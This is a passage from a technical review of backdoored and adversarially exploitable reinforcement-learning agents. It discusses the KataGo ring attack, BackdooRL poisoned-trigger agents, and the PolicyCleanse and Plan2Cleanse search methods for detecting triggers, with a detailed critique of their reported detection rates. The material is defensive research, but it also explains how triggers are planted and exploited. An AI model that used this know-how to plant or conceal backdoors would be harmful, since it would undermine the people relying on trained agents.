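Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of matches, but it beat the adversarial opponent 99% of the time. The attack therefore worked through what the runner observed, as an action-sequence trigger does. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of matches in this game, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

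The attack was less consistent elsewhere. In Sumo with humanoids, the adversarial opponent knelt in the middle of the arena, and one agent fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other agents, the adversarial opponents did worse than ordinary ones. The attack also performed poorly in Sumo with ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the target agent observes fewer joint positions from an ant opponent (15) than from a humanoid (24), so the opponent controls less of what the target sees.

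### The same problem in Go

These weaknesses also occur in agents that play far better than humans. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. They trained an opponent that learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Training used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that plays much better than the best humans. It loses to amateurs, so it had learned to exploit a weakness in KataGo rather than to play Go well.

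This looks much like a backdoor from the outside. KataGo plays very well until an unusual pattern appears, and then it loses, even though it typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. A Go expert on the team learned the pattern from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot that someone else ran.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack almost stopped working, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against an updated KataGo.

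In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a longer version of this defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds, and the third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. Newly trained attackers beat all three. One attacker won 81% of games against the defender trained for nine rounds, using less than 5% of that defender's training compute.

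More computation during the game reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. A KataGo network from May 2024 still lost 56% of games when it searched very deeply before each move. These experiments date from June 2024, so they don't show how the Go programs of 2026 would fare. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still uses the KataGo attack as an example of how vulnerable trained agents are. It also describes MADRID, a method that doesn't require training an opponent to find situations in which an agent plays badly.

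### How much a clean result proves

Guo and colleagues consider whether their pseudo-triggers are "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. They reply that their search found nothing on clean agents, and that most of the sequences it found on Trojan agents resembled the attacker's trigger more than ordinary play did. Chen and colleagues measured this resemblance. For the humanoid, the sequences they found averaged 2.5 units from the planted trigger, compared with 3.7 for ordinary play.

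The first part of the reply depends on how thorough the search was. Neither Guo and colleagues' search nor Chen and colleagues' was as thorough as Gleave and colleagues' attack, which is known to work on clean humanoids. Guo and colleagues' search acts for 10 steps against a humanoid and then waits for 50. If each training round is a single run of 60 steps, as their algorithm suggests, 2,500 rounds come to 150,000 steps, less than 1% of the 20 million that Gleave and colleagues used. Gleave and colleagues' opponents could also act for the whole match and react to the agent. Chen and colleagues' humanoid sequences, like Guo and colleagues', are only 10 steps long.

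The search's objective may also affect what it finds. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to withstand attacks, warns that an attacker trained only to minimise the robot's reward may stop improving and remain weak. Its own attacker also gets a reward for causing safety failures. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both base their searches on the negated reward, so a search that finds no trigger may have stalled.

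The reply is more convincing for the ant. The candidate sequences are longer (40 steps in PolicyCleanse and 60 in Plan2Cleanse), and the more thorough attack by Gleave and colleagues also had little success with ants, although they tested it in Sumo rather than Run to Goal.

Outside Sumo, Guo and colleagues' clean and Trojan agents also differ in more than the backdoor. The clean agents are networks without memory trained by reinforcement learning, while the Trojan agents are recurrent networks trained by imitation. These differences might cause some of the failures. A fairer comparison would use clean agents that are recurrent networks trained to imitate only clean recordings.

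The resemblance to the attacker's trigger is better evidence, but ordinary play is a weak baseline because attackers choose triggers that differ from it. Comparing against random sequences, or sequences that make clean agents fail, would be a harder test. Someone inspecting a real suspect agent can't check for this resemblance, because the attacker's trigger is unknown.

### Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness

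The most useful check is to play the sequence against several clean agents that other people trained for the same task. If they also fail, the weakness probably comes from the task or the training method. For instance, the attack on KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. Human players have since used the ring strategy to beat several more. If only the suspect agent fails, a backdoor is more likely but not certain. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found signs that even successive versions of KataGo have their own weaknesses.

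An inspector can also run the same search on clean agents of the same design, extending it until they fail too, and compare how much searching it took to make each one fail. If the suspect agent fails within a few hundred episodes and the clean agents fail only after millions of steps, a planted trigger is the likelier explanation.

The agent's behavior after the sequence ends may provide another clue. A BackdooRL agent keeps failing as long as it remembers the trigger, whereas an agent with an ordinary weakness might recover once its opponent stops. The inspector would have to stop the opponent before the agent falls, since a fallen humanoid has lost its balance whether or not it has a backdoor.

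Two other checks don't reliably distinguish a planted trigger from an attack on a clean agent. Hiding the opponent from the agent would block both a planted trigger and the attack by Gleave and colleagues. Unusual activity inside the network isn't conclusive either, because the opponents in that attack also produced highly unusual activations in clean agents.

The distinction between triggers and other failures is sometimes unclear. Guo and colleagues suspect that their Trojan agents for Sumo, which even an untrained opponent could set off, had overfit to normal opponents. The attacker planted the failure, but what activates it is close to an ordinary inability to handle new situations.

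Someone deciding whether to use an agent often doesn't need to know where a weakness came from. If an opponent can realistically perform the sequence that triggers it, the agent is unsafe against that opponent. An attacker could find an ordinary weakness with the same kind of search the inspector uses. The origin matters more to a buyer who wants to hold the supplier responsible or is considering the supplier's other agents.

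Whether a trigger was planted or is an ordinary weakness can also affect the choice of repair. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the adversarial opponent, the opponent's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new opponent, which tripped the runner and won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. Retraining against one sequence may be enough to remove a single planted trigger, but an agent with ordinary weaknesses is likely to have others.

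## Searching by training an opponent

PolicyCleanse, like the attack by Gleave and colleagues, trains an opponent against a frozen target agent. But its opponent can act for only a few steps and must then stand still while the target fails or recovers. *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022) first described the method, under the name TrojanSeeker. The version published in 2023 has some different results, which affect how many runs an inspector should plan for.

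### One training run

The opponent being trained, here called the searcher, is a small neural network with two layers of 64 neurons. It has no memory, so it chooses each action based only on the current state of the match.

Each match begins with an acting phase of $N$ steps, where $N$ is 40 for Run to Goal with ants and 10 for the three humanoid games. After every step the searcher receives the target's reward with the sign reversed, so it gains whatever the target loses. The searcher then stands still for $M = 50$ steps while the inspector adds up the target's rewards and reverses the sign:

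$$R_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M-1} R(s_t, a_t, b_t).$$

At the end the searcher receives the final reward $F$ of 1,000 or −1,000 points, depending on whether the target met the failure rule. For the ant, the rule compares $R_{\text{sum}}$ with a threshold, which the first version of the paper fixed at 70 instead of calculating it from reference runs. Over many matches, the searcher learns to maximise the average of

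$$-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, b_t) + \gamma^N F.$$

With a discount factor of 0.995, a final reward of 1,000 is worth about 818 at the start of an ant match and 951 at the start of a humanoid match.

The searcher learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its network produces a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, so the searcher tries something slightly different in each match. For every action it took, PPO estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is how much better things went than expected. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. If $\rho_t$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

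$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 0.8, 1.2)\, \hat{A}_t\right),$$

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no extra gain in that update, so one lucky match can't overturn the whole policy.

The advantage estimate shrinks the influence of later events by a factor of 0.95 per step, in addition to the discount. Until the searcher has learned to predict its future reward, the final reward therefore keeps about 60% of its weight at the first of 10 humanoid actions, but only about 11% at the first of 40 ant actions. If an ant's trigger depends on the opponent's early movements, the searcher should take longer to learn it.

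Guo and colleagues keep the environment's seed fixed throughout a training run because even the attacker's own trigger works from only about 70% of starting states, and a different starting state can effectively be a different game. They then train new searchers in parallel on other seeds.

### Why the searcher waits

A triggered agent takes time to fail. To see how long, Guo and colleagues ran the attacker's losing and winning policies separately, each against an opponent that moved at random. The losing policy clearly earned less over time, but the difference was hard to see in the first few steps. They concluded that it is safer to compare accumulated rewards after about 40 steps or more.

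The times that Wang and colleagues measured for the original BackdooRL attack suggest that a 50-step wait is about right for humanoids. Their losing policy took an average of 40 to 63 steps to lose in the three humanoid games, and a humanoid match in the search lasts 60 steps. The ant's losing policy took 223 steps, but an ant match in the search ends after 90. A triggered ant will usually still be in the race when the inspector judges it, so the inspector has to look at its return instead of waiting for a defeat. To reach the threshold of 70, the ant must lose an average of 1.4 points per step during the wait, and that total is far less than the 1,000 points it would lose for a defeat.

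Guo and colleagues also tested waits of 20 to 60 steps on 50 humanoid agents. Detection improved with longer waits and was best at 50 steps, and they report the same conclusion for ants. The test counted an agent as detected if the search succeeded on any of 60 seeds, so moderate changes in the success rate per seed would barely affect the result. A search that succeeds on only 5% of seeds would still detect about 95% of agents. If shorter waits noticeably reduced detection, that rate must have been very low for at least some agents.

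Waiting creates a problem when standing still is the trigger, as it was in the main BackdooRL experiments, because the searcher then performs the trigger in every match. If a humanoid then falls, the searcher receives 1,000 points whatever it did beforehand, so it cannot learn from the reward. The inspector would correctly classify the agent as infected but would record the wrong movements as the trigger. An inspector can check for this by running a few matches in which the opponent stands still from the start.

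### Why an approximate trigger is enough

In the first version of the paper, Guo and colleagues tested how closely the opponent has to match the attacker's trigger. They added random changes of increasing size to the real trigger and recorded the agent's rewards over 1,000 runs in each of three games. The agent did worst after the exact trigger, and the damage shrank gradually as the changes grew. The paper calls this trigger smoothness, or smooth degradation.

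Smoothness probably comes from how the attacker trains the agent. The recordings that a BackdooRL agent imitates contain the trigger and normal play, but little in between. The network isn't trained to ignore actions that almost match the trigger, so it tends to react to them.

Smoothness also lets the searcher improve gradually, because movements closer to the trigger should make the target fail in a larger share of matches. The searcher needs this difference in failure rates because its final reward is all or nothing, so a single unsuccessful match doesn't show whether its movements were close to the trigger.

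The lengths of the sequences also suggest that a partial match is enough to set off the agent. The humanoid searcher acts for only 10 steps, so it cannot perform a complete 25-step trigger. When Guo and colleagues varied the trigger from 10 to 50 steps without changing the search, the search worked at every length tested and did better against longer triggers, even though 10 steps cover only a fifth of a 50-step trigger. One explanation is that longer triggers produce stronger backdoors, as Wang and colleagues found. A longer trigger may also contain more short stretches that can set off the agent.

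The evidence for smoothness is weaker for ants. Guo and colleagues plotted the sequences with t-SNE, which maps complex data onto a flat surface so that similar items tend to appear close together. The pseudo-triggers for humanoids clustered near the attacker's trigger, but for ants the attacker's trigger lay on the boundary between ordinary play and the pseudo-triggers. Distances between clusters on such a map are unreliable, but the plot suggests that the ant searcher often found another way to make the agent fail instead of approximating the trigger.

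The published version leaves out the smoothness experiment. It justifies the search by pointing to the triggered agent's falling rewards, and explains that the matches are inexact because a network may not learn the exact trigger pattern. Trigger smoothness is therefore best treated as a property of the BackdooRL agents in that experiment. The hard-coded backdoors described earlier show that an attacker can build an agent without it.

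### What the search found

Guo and colleagues tested the search on 50 Trojan agents for each pairing of body and game. They report that it succeeded within 2,000 iterations on at least 11.6% of the 500 seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. One success is enough to classify an agent as infected, and the search never succeeded on the 50 clean agents. They therefore report 100% accuracy within 2,500 iterations when searches run on many seeds in parallel.

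The target's rewards fell in a similar way after a pseudo-trigger and after the attacker's trigger, so the pseudo-triggers did comparable damage.

The first version of the paper reported much higher rates, with success on at least 46.7% of seeds and a median above 60% after 2,000 iterations. The rates probably fell partly because the published version tests two more kinds of Trojan agent, one that acts at random after the trigger and one that stands still. The search found triggers for both less often than for the original BackdooRL agents, which lose on purpose. The figures of 11.6% and 36.6% are minimums, so they probably come from the added agents.

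The published version also uses a different threshold for the ant, which could have lowered the ant's rate further. This change can't explain a lower rate for humanoids, because both versions define failure for them as a fall.

### How many seeds an inspector needs

Guo and colleagues report that three seeds are enough to detect every Trojan agent. For each of 50 agents, they drew random sets of seeds 1,000 times and counted how often at least one seed in the set led to a trigger. With one seed, detection was about 80% in three of the four games, and it reached 100% with three seeds.

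This is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 11.6%. Seeds act like independent random tries, so the chance of at least one success in $K$ seeds is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the success rate per seed. At 11.6% per seed, three seeds give $1 - 0.884^3$, or about 31%. On average, an inspector testing 50 such agents with three seeds each would catch about 15 and pass the other 35. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates Guo and colleagues report.

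| Success rate per seed | Where the rate comes from | Chance of detection with three seeds | Seeds needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% | Minimum for ants, published version | 31% | 25 |
| 36.6% | Minimum for humanoids, published version | 75% | 7 |
| 46.7% | Minimum for all games, first version | 85% | 5 |
| 80% | Three of the four games, test with one seed | 99% | 2 |

The claim about three seeds is correct if the success rate per seed is 80%. But the detection rate with a single seed, averaged over agents, is the same quantity as the success rate per seed, so 80% and 11.6% can't both describe the same agents searched in the same way.

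They most likely describe different agents. Both versions of the paper report the same results for the test of seed numbers, and the first version covers only the original BackdooRL agents, so Guo and colleagues probably did not repeat the test after adding the agents that act at random or stand still. Chen and colleagues later tested PolicyCleanse on their own BackdooRL agents and measured a rate of about 60% for both bodies, which supports this explanation.

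The searches may also have differed in length. Chen and colleagues attribute the 80% rate for humanoids to a setting with 3,000 episodes. Longer runs would help, but probably not enough to close the gap. If each iteration had the same chance of success, extending the search from 2,000 to 3,000 iterations would raise a rate of 36.6% to about 50%, and a rate of 11.6% to about 17%.

Differences between agents don't explain the gap either, because they make searching with three seeds less effective. If the search succeeds on every seed for half the agents and on 60% of seeds for the other half, the average success rate is still 80%, but three seeds detect about 97% of the agents instead of 99%.

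A rate of 80% also exceeds the share of starting states from which the attacker's own trigger works, which is about 70%. The searcher can exceed that share because it adapts to one seed and can find a sequence that works where the attacker's doesn't. The result therefore depends on more than how well the search recovers the planted trigger.

An inspector doesn't know in advance what a triggered agent will do, so 25 seeds is a more sensible minimum than three. Checking 50 agents would require more. If each seed has a success rate of 11.6%, an inspector would need 56 seeds per agent for a 95% chance of catching all 50.

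The first version of the paper classified an agent as infected only if the share of successful seeds exceeded a cut-off, for which it suggested 0.1. This protects against a single false alarm but makes weak backdoors harder to detect. With 25 seeds, at least three would have to succeed, and an agent with a success rate of 11.6% would produce that many only about 57% of the time.

### What the search costs

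The search times given earlier, 138 minutes for the ant and 154 for the humanoid, are for 1,000 iterations on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card. Guo and colleagues consider these times acceptable because training a competitive agent from scratch takes millions of iterations.

They don't say whether these times cover one seed or a batch of seeds running in parallel. Searching 25 seeds for 2,000 iterations each would take almost five days for one ant if the time covers a single seed, but under five hours if it covers all 25.

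The times suggest that each iteration included many matches, unless the times cover many seeds. If an iteration were a single 90-step match on one seed, the ant search would have simulated only about 11 steps per second. MuJoCo normally runs far faster than that, even with a neural network choosing each player's actions. If each iteration did include many matches, the search was more thorough than the number of iterations suggests.

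### How the search goes wrong

The searcher can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would do better. Before its first success, every match ends with the same 1,000-point penalty, so the searcher can learn only from differences in the target's rewards during the acting phase, when a triggered agent has barely started to fail. PPO might therefore train an ant searcher to get in the target's way, which reduces the target's reward by a few points per step, and to gradually stop trying the movements that would set off the backdoor, because they bring less immediate reward.

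Chen and colleagues replace the trained searcher with a planning algorithm partly because gradient-based methods in general can get stuck in local optima, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their finding that random actions do about as well as PolicyCleanse on ants is consistent with a searcher that learns little of use before its first success. It doesn't prove that the searcher gets stuck, because ants may be easy to trigger by accident.

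Running more seeds helps because each new searcher starts from scratch. When a searcher fails on one seed, it may have got stuck, or the backdoor may not work from that starting position. An inspector could find out which by keeping the same environment seed and training several searchers with different initial weights. If some succeed and others don't, the backdoor works from that starting position, and further attempts on the same seed may be as useful as new seeds.

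Backdoors that do little damage are also harder to find. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates for agents that act at random or stand still to those agents' lower failure rates once triggered, which were at most 39.4% for ants and 75.9% for humanoids. If the agent doesn't fail, the searcher gets no bonus, even for performing the trigger perfectly.

Such backdoors are also less useful to an attacker. The BackdooRL ant that Wang and colleagues tested lost 45.0% of its games without a trigger. If both papers count failures the same way, a triggered ant that fails 39.4% of the time is hardly worse than an ordinary one. The humanoid variants are more worrying, because a failure rate as high as 75.9% could still be useful to an attacker.

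An attacker can also weaken the backdoor by poisoning fewer recordings. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ants, the triggered agent won 26.0% of its games when 40% of the recordings were poisoned, and 44.2% when 10% were. Guo and colleagues poisoned at least 20% of the recordings to make the attack as effective as possible. Their detection rates therefore apply to fairly strong backdoors, and the search would probably detect weaker ones less often.

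Almost any unfamiliar movement sets off the Trojan agents in Sumo, so a successful search there is little evidence that the searcher learns well. The inspector can conclude that something is wrong with the agent, but not that the recorded sequence resembles the attacker's trigger. The inspector can check for this situation by trying random movements before training a searcher. If they work as often as the trained searcher's movements, training has not improved the search.

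In Sumo, Wang and colleagues got the best results when the opponent began the trigger about 60 steps into the match. A humanoid search match lasts only 60 steps, and the searcher acts only in the first 10. If Guo and colleagues' Trojan agents learned from recordings with the same delay, the search set off their backdoors well before the attacker would have. The timing evidently didn't matter for agents this sensitive, but a searcher that acts only at the start would miss a backdoor that responds only late in a match. To catch one, an inspector could let the match run normally for a while before the searcher takes control of the opponent.

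## Searching by planning

PolicyCleanse stores what it learns about a target agent in the weights of the opponent it trains, so an update that encourages one movement can wipe out progress towards another. A planning search instead records the sequences of movements it has tried and how badly the target did after each one, so it can return to the middle of a promising sequence and change only the ending. Chen and colleagues built Plan2Cleanse on Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method.

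### Monte Carlo tree search

The tree in Monte Carlo tree search represents possible futures. Its root is the current position, and each branch is an action that leads to the next position. Even a short game has too many futures to include them all, so the program grows the tree a little at a time, mostly where results have been good. "Monte Carlo" refers to the random trials it uses to estimate how good a position is.

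Each round has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows existing branches until it reaches a position where it can add a new one.
2. Expansion: it adds an action that it has not tried there.
3. Rollout: it plays on from the new position with a simple rule, often random moves, and adds up the rewards.
4. Backup: it goes back along the path and updates the estimated value of every action on it.

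During selection the program has to divide its time between actions that have done well and actions it has barely tried. The usual rule, known as UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's average result so far, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ counts the times the program took this action there, and $c$ sets how much it explores. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. One action averages 0.6 over 90 tries and another averages 0.3 over 10. Their scores are 0.83 and 0.98, so the program tries the weaker action next, because its average is less certain.

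UCT works when the program can try every action several times. An opponent's action in the wrestling and running games consists of 8 or 17 continuous numbers, so the program also needs rules for when to add a new action and where to look for it. Progressive widening is a common rule for when to add one. It limits a position to $kN(s)^{\alpha}$ actions after $N(s)$ visits. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$ in a search for failures in aircraft software, which allows about 25 actions after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000.

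### Growing a tree of opponent movements

In Plan2Cleanse the branches are the opponent's actions. The target's policy stays fixed and responds at every step. From a given starting state, the search looks for the sequence of $T$ opponent actions that does the target the most harm:

$$\max_{b_1,\ldots,b_T} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right].$$

The search produces a fixed list of movements, whereas the opponent that PolicyCleanse trains reacts to the state of the match. An inspector can easily record and replay the list, but it may stop working if the match starts from a slightly different position.

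In each round, the program first moves down the tree to a position and adds an opponent action there. It simulates one step with the target's response, then runs a rollout for the remaining steps. The published pseudocode doesn't specify how to choose between existing branches on the way down, or what the opponent does during the rollout. Anyone reimplementing the method must take these rules from the paper's public code or supply their own.

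The tree can't cover long sequences evenly. With only two actions at each position, it would contain about 1,000 sequences of 10 steps, the length Chen and colleagues use for the humanoid and the radio network, and about $10^{18}$ sequences of 60 steps, the length they use for the ant. A search of 1,000 episodes can therefore examine only a small part of the ant's tree, and rollouts have to fill in much of each sequence.

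For the backup, Plan2Cleanse replaces the usual average with a maximum:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t,b_t) \leftarrow -R(s_t,a_t,b_t) + \gamma \max_{b_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1},b_{t+1}).$$

The search scores an opponent action as the immediate harm it does plus the greatest harm from any continuation found so far. This suits a search for triggers because most continuations of a trigger's first movement do not complete the trigger. If one continuation in 100 makes the target fail, averaging over all of them would reduce its effect to 1%, while taking the maximum preserves it.

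Chen and colleagues adapted a method from robotics to decide where to look for new actions. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) divides the space of actions into Voronoi cells, one for each action tried so far. A cell contains every point closer to its action than to any other tried action. With probability $\omega$ the program samples a new action from anywhere in the space, and otherwise from the cell of the best action so far. That cell shrinks as the program tries more actions nearby, so the search gradually concentrates on a smaller region.

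The method was meant for problems in which success comes in jumps, such as fitting one more object into a storage room. Finding a backdoor that switches on or off is a similar problem. The program doesn't need to draw the cells, because it can sample random points until one is closer to the best action than to any other. Earlier methods cut the space into pieces and had to choose which dimension to cut each time, which becomes difficult in high dimensions. Kim and colleagues tested their method on functions with up to 20 dimensions, enough for a single action of the ant or the humanoid.

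Chen and colleagues found that detection barely changed across a wide range of $\omega$. This could mean that the tree matters more than the cells. They don't report results for the search without the cells, which would test this directly.

### A two-step example

Suppose an opponent's action is a single number between 0 and 1, a sequence has two steps, and there is no discounting. The program has tried three first actions, each with two different second actions. The table shows how many points the target lost.

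| First action | Its cell | Loss at step 1 | Losses at step 2 | Value by maximum | Value by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.35 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.7 | 1 | 6 and 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 to 1 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 5 | 4.5 |

The boundaries between cells lie halfway between neighbouring actions. The best first action is 0.5 if each action is judged by its most harmful continuation, because one continuation of 0.5 made the target lose 6 points. Judging by the average continuation would make 0.9 the best, because it does a little harm whichever actions follow.

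If $\omega$ is 0.2, the program samples its next first action from the best cell, between 0.35 and 0.7, with probability 0.8 and from the whole range otherwise. The new action therefore falls in the best cell with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.87$. If the program draws 0.6, the new action's cell runs from 0.55 to 0.75, taken partly from the cell of 0.5 and partly from that of 0.9.

The action 0.6 makes the target lose 2 points. The program then tries 0.3 as the second action, and the target loses 1 more, so 0.6 has a value of 3 and looks worse than 0.5. On the next visit, the program tries 0.8 as the second action, and the target loses 10 points. The backup raises the value of 0.6 to $2 + 10 = 12$, making it the best first action.

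The search now narrows at both steps. It usually samples first actions between 0.55 and 0.75, a range of 0.2 instead of 0.35. After a first action of 0.6, it usually samples second actions between 0.55 and 1, which is the cell of 0.8. If it stopped here, it would report the sequence 0.6, 0.8 as its best candidate.

The program would have missed this sequence if it had discarded 0.6 after the first poor result. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by returning to the newest action a set number of times before adding another.

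### When the maximum is too high

Taking the maximum is safe if the same actions always lead to the same result, because the best recorded result can then be reproduced. Kim and colleagues designed their tree search for such deterministic environments. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020), which extends the sampling method to uncertain problems, points out this limitation.

If the outcome depends partly on chance, the maximum records the luckiest run. Suppose a harmless movement happens to coincide with a stumble in 5% of runs, and the target loses 10 points when it stumbles. The movement's true average is 0.5 points, but after 50 tries there is a 92% chance that at least one stumble has occurred and the movement has been assigned a value of 10. Further tries can't correct this, because the pseudocode for Plan2Cleanse keeps the highest total recorded for an action. The search may then use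 many episodes to test variations of a movement that does nothing.

Chen and colleagues replay each candidate sequence before accepting it because the search picked the original run for its extreme result. They average all the replays, whatever their results, which gives a fair estimate of what the sequence does.

A compromise between the average and the maximum could reduce the problem during the search itself. Dam (2025), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, combines values with a power mean,

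$$\left(\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\, Q(s,a)^p\right)^{1/p},$$

which equals the average when $p$ is 1 and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Applied to the results of the harmless movement, it would give 0.5 for $p = 1$, 2.2 for $p = 2$ and 6.9 for $p = 8$.

Dam also tested the search by Kim and colleagues on simulated bodies with noise in their actions, movements and observations. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored 412 points, against 5,217 for UCT with a fixed grid of actions. On a humanoid it did better than UCT, with −49 against −137. Dam attributes the low score on Hopper to the method's assumption that the environment is deterministic. That assumption was just as wrong for the noisy humanoid, so something else about the two tasks must matter too.

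Using the maximum can also help when a controller responds to its trigger only some of the time. If a radio controller responds on one attempt in ten, the average would be a tenth of the trigger's real effect, and the search might abandon it. With the maximum, the one success still counts, and the search continues nearby. This may help explain why Plan2Cleanse did so much better than PolicyCleanse on controllers that rarely respond.

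### Detection rates

Chen and colleagues trained ten Trojan policies per environment, each on 2,000 ordinary episodes and 500 poisoned ones. Some triggers were hand-designed movements, such as bending a particular limb, and others were random action sequences. The table shows each method's trigger detection success rate (TDSR) over 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The standard deviation follows the ± sign.

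| Target | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% ± 23.5 | 59.5% ± 17.5 | 94.6% ± 3.2 |
| Humanoid | 3.0% ± 2.1 | 60.9% ± 8.3 | 99.7% ± 1.0 |
| Radio controller, highly responsive | 1.3% ± 0.6 | 94.9% ± 1.6 | 93.6% ± 2.7 |
| Radio controller, moderately responsive | 2.0% ± 0.6 | 48.4% ± 20.8 | 90.6% ± 6.5 |
| Radio controller, minimally responsive | 1.5% ± 0.8 | 12.1% ± 13.3 | 73.5% ± 17.8 |

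PolicyCleanse did slightly better on the highly responsive controllers, but with so few controllers, the gap of 1.3 percentage points could easily be chance. Both methods did worse on less responsive controllers, and PolicyCleanse's performance dropped much more. Chen and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable on moderately responsive controllers, which doesn't match their own figures of 48.4% and 90.6%.

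Searching more seeds can make up for a low success rate. If seeds are independent and every controller is equally hard, three seeds would give Plan2Cleanse a 98% chance of at least one success on a minimally responsive controller. PolicyCleanse would need 24 seeds for a 95% chance, and random search would need 199. In practice, PolicyCleanse might need many more on some controllers. The standard deviation of its success rate is larger than the average, which suggests it found almost nothing on several of them.

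The starting position also affects detection. Chen and colleagues grouped the radio simulator tests by the honest devices' distance from the base station and found the backdoor harder to detect when the devices were close, because a strong signal masks the trigger's effect. For distant devices, Plan2Cleanse succeeded on 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40%. An inspector with limited time should therefore start where the honest devices have the weakest connections. A clean controller is also more likely to drop those devices, so the inspector should run the same test on a clean controller for comparison.

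No independent group appears to have repeated this comparison as of October 2026. Chen and colleagues ran PolicyCleanse themselves and limited it to 1,000 episodes. The original paper used 1,000 iterations, each of which may have included many matches, so PolicyCleanse may have had less training in this comparison. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not the results on the radio controllers, where PolicyCleanse did well with the same limit as long as the backdoor responded reliably.

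### What random search reveals

The comparison with random search suggests that training the opponent in PolicyCleanse helped hardly at all for ants but a great deal for humanoids. Guo and colleagues' paper couldn't show this because they didn't try random search on their Trojan agents.

As estimated earlier from the random search results, about 0.09% of random sequences activate the ant's backdoor and 0.003% activate the humanoid's, assuming independent tries and equally difficult seeds. The same calculation gives an effective chance of success per episode for the other two methods. Dividing this by the chance for random search gives the number of random episodes equivalent to one guided episode.

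| Target | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Humanoid | 31 | 190 |
| Radio controller, highly responsive | 230 | 210 |
| Radio controller, moderately responsive | 33 | 120 |
| Radio controller, minimally responsive | 9 | 88 |

The larger numbers are rough, because random search succeeded on so few seeds outside the ant. Still, although the rates of 94.6% on the ant and 99.7% on the humanoid look similar, one episode of Plan2Cleanse replaced only about three random episodes on the ant and almost 200 on the humanoid.

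Chen and colleagues suggest that ants are easy to trigger by accident because they have a more limited range of movement. The length of the sequences may matter too. BackdooRL triggers are usually 25 steps long. A random sequence of 60 steps contains 36 different stretches of that length, any of which might come close enough to the trigger, while a humanoid sequence of 10 steps is too short to contain any.

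Some of random search's successes on the ant might be false alarms unrelated to the backdoor. But Plan2Cleanse, which searches harder, found nothing on clean ants, so false alarms that survive a replay are probably rare.

An inspector can run a random search before either of the other methods. It doesn't require training or the ability to reset the simulator to the middle of a match. At a success rate of 58.6% per seed, four seeds would detect an average Trojan ant 97% of the time. For the humanoid, an inspector would need 99 seeds for a 95% chance of detection, so a guided search is worth the extra work.

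### Steps per trigger

Chen and colleagues also counted how many simulated steps each method needed to find a valid trigger. On the humanoid, Plan2Cleanse needed 46 steps on average and PolicyCleanse needed 765. On the ant, Plan2Cleanse needed 384 and PolicyCleanse needed 1,296.

These averages probably leave out the unsuccessful seeds, or they count every trigger found, including the many easy ones that follow a first success. They can't be average times to the first success over all seeds. A PolicyCleanse match with a humanoid lasts 60 steps in the original design, so 765 steps is about 13 matches. If a first trigger usually took 13 matches, the method would almost never use up its 1,000 episodes, yet it failed on 39% of seeds.

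The comparison may also include the 50 steps of waiting in each PolicyCleanse match, which are not part of the search. If it does, PolicyCleanse used about 13 matches per humanoid trigger, and Plan2Cleanse used the equivalent of about five 10-step sequences. Plan2Cleanse's advantage would then shrink from a factor of 17 to 3 on the humanoid and from 3.4 to 2.3 on the ant.

Plan2Cleanse's figure of 46 steps probably excludes the replay. The losing policy in the original BackdooRL attack took 54 steps on average to lose a humanoid race, so a replay long enough to confirm a failure could take more steps than the search.

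### Noisy and sparse rewards

Chen and colleagues found triggers about as often with noisy rewards as without, although they used 30 seeds for this test instead of 500. The similar rates are surprising because the search takes the maximum of its results, and noise makes some results look better than they are.

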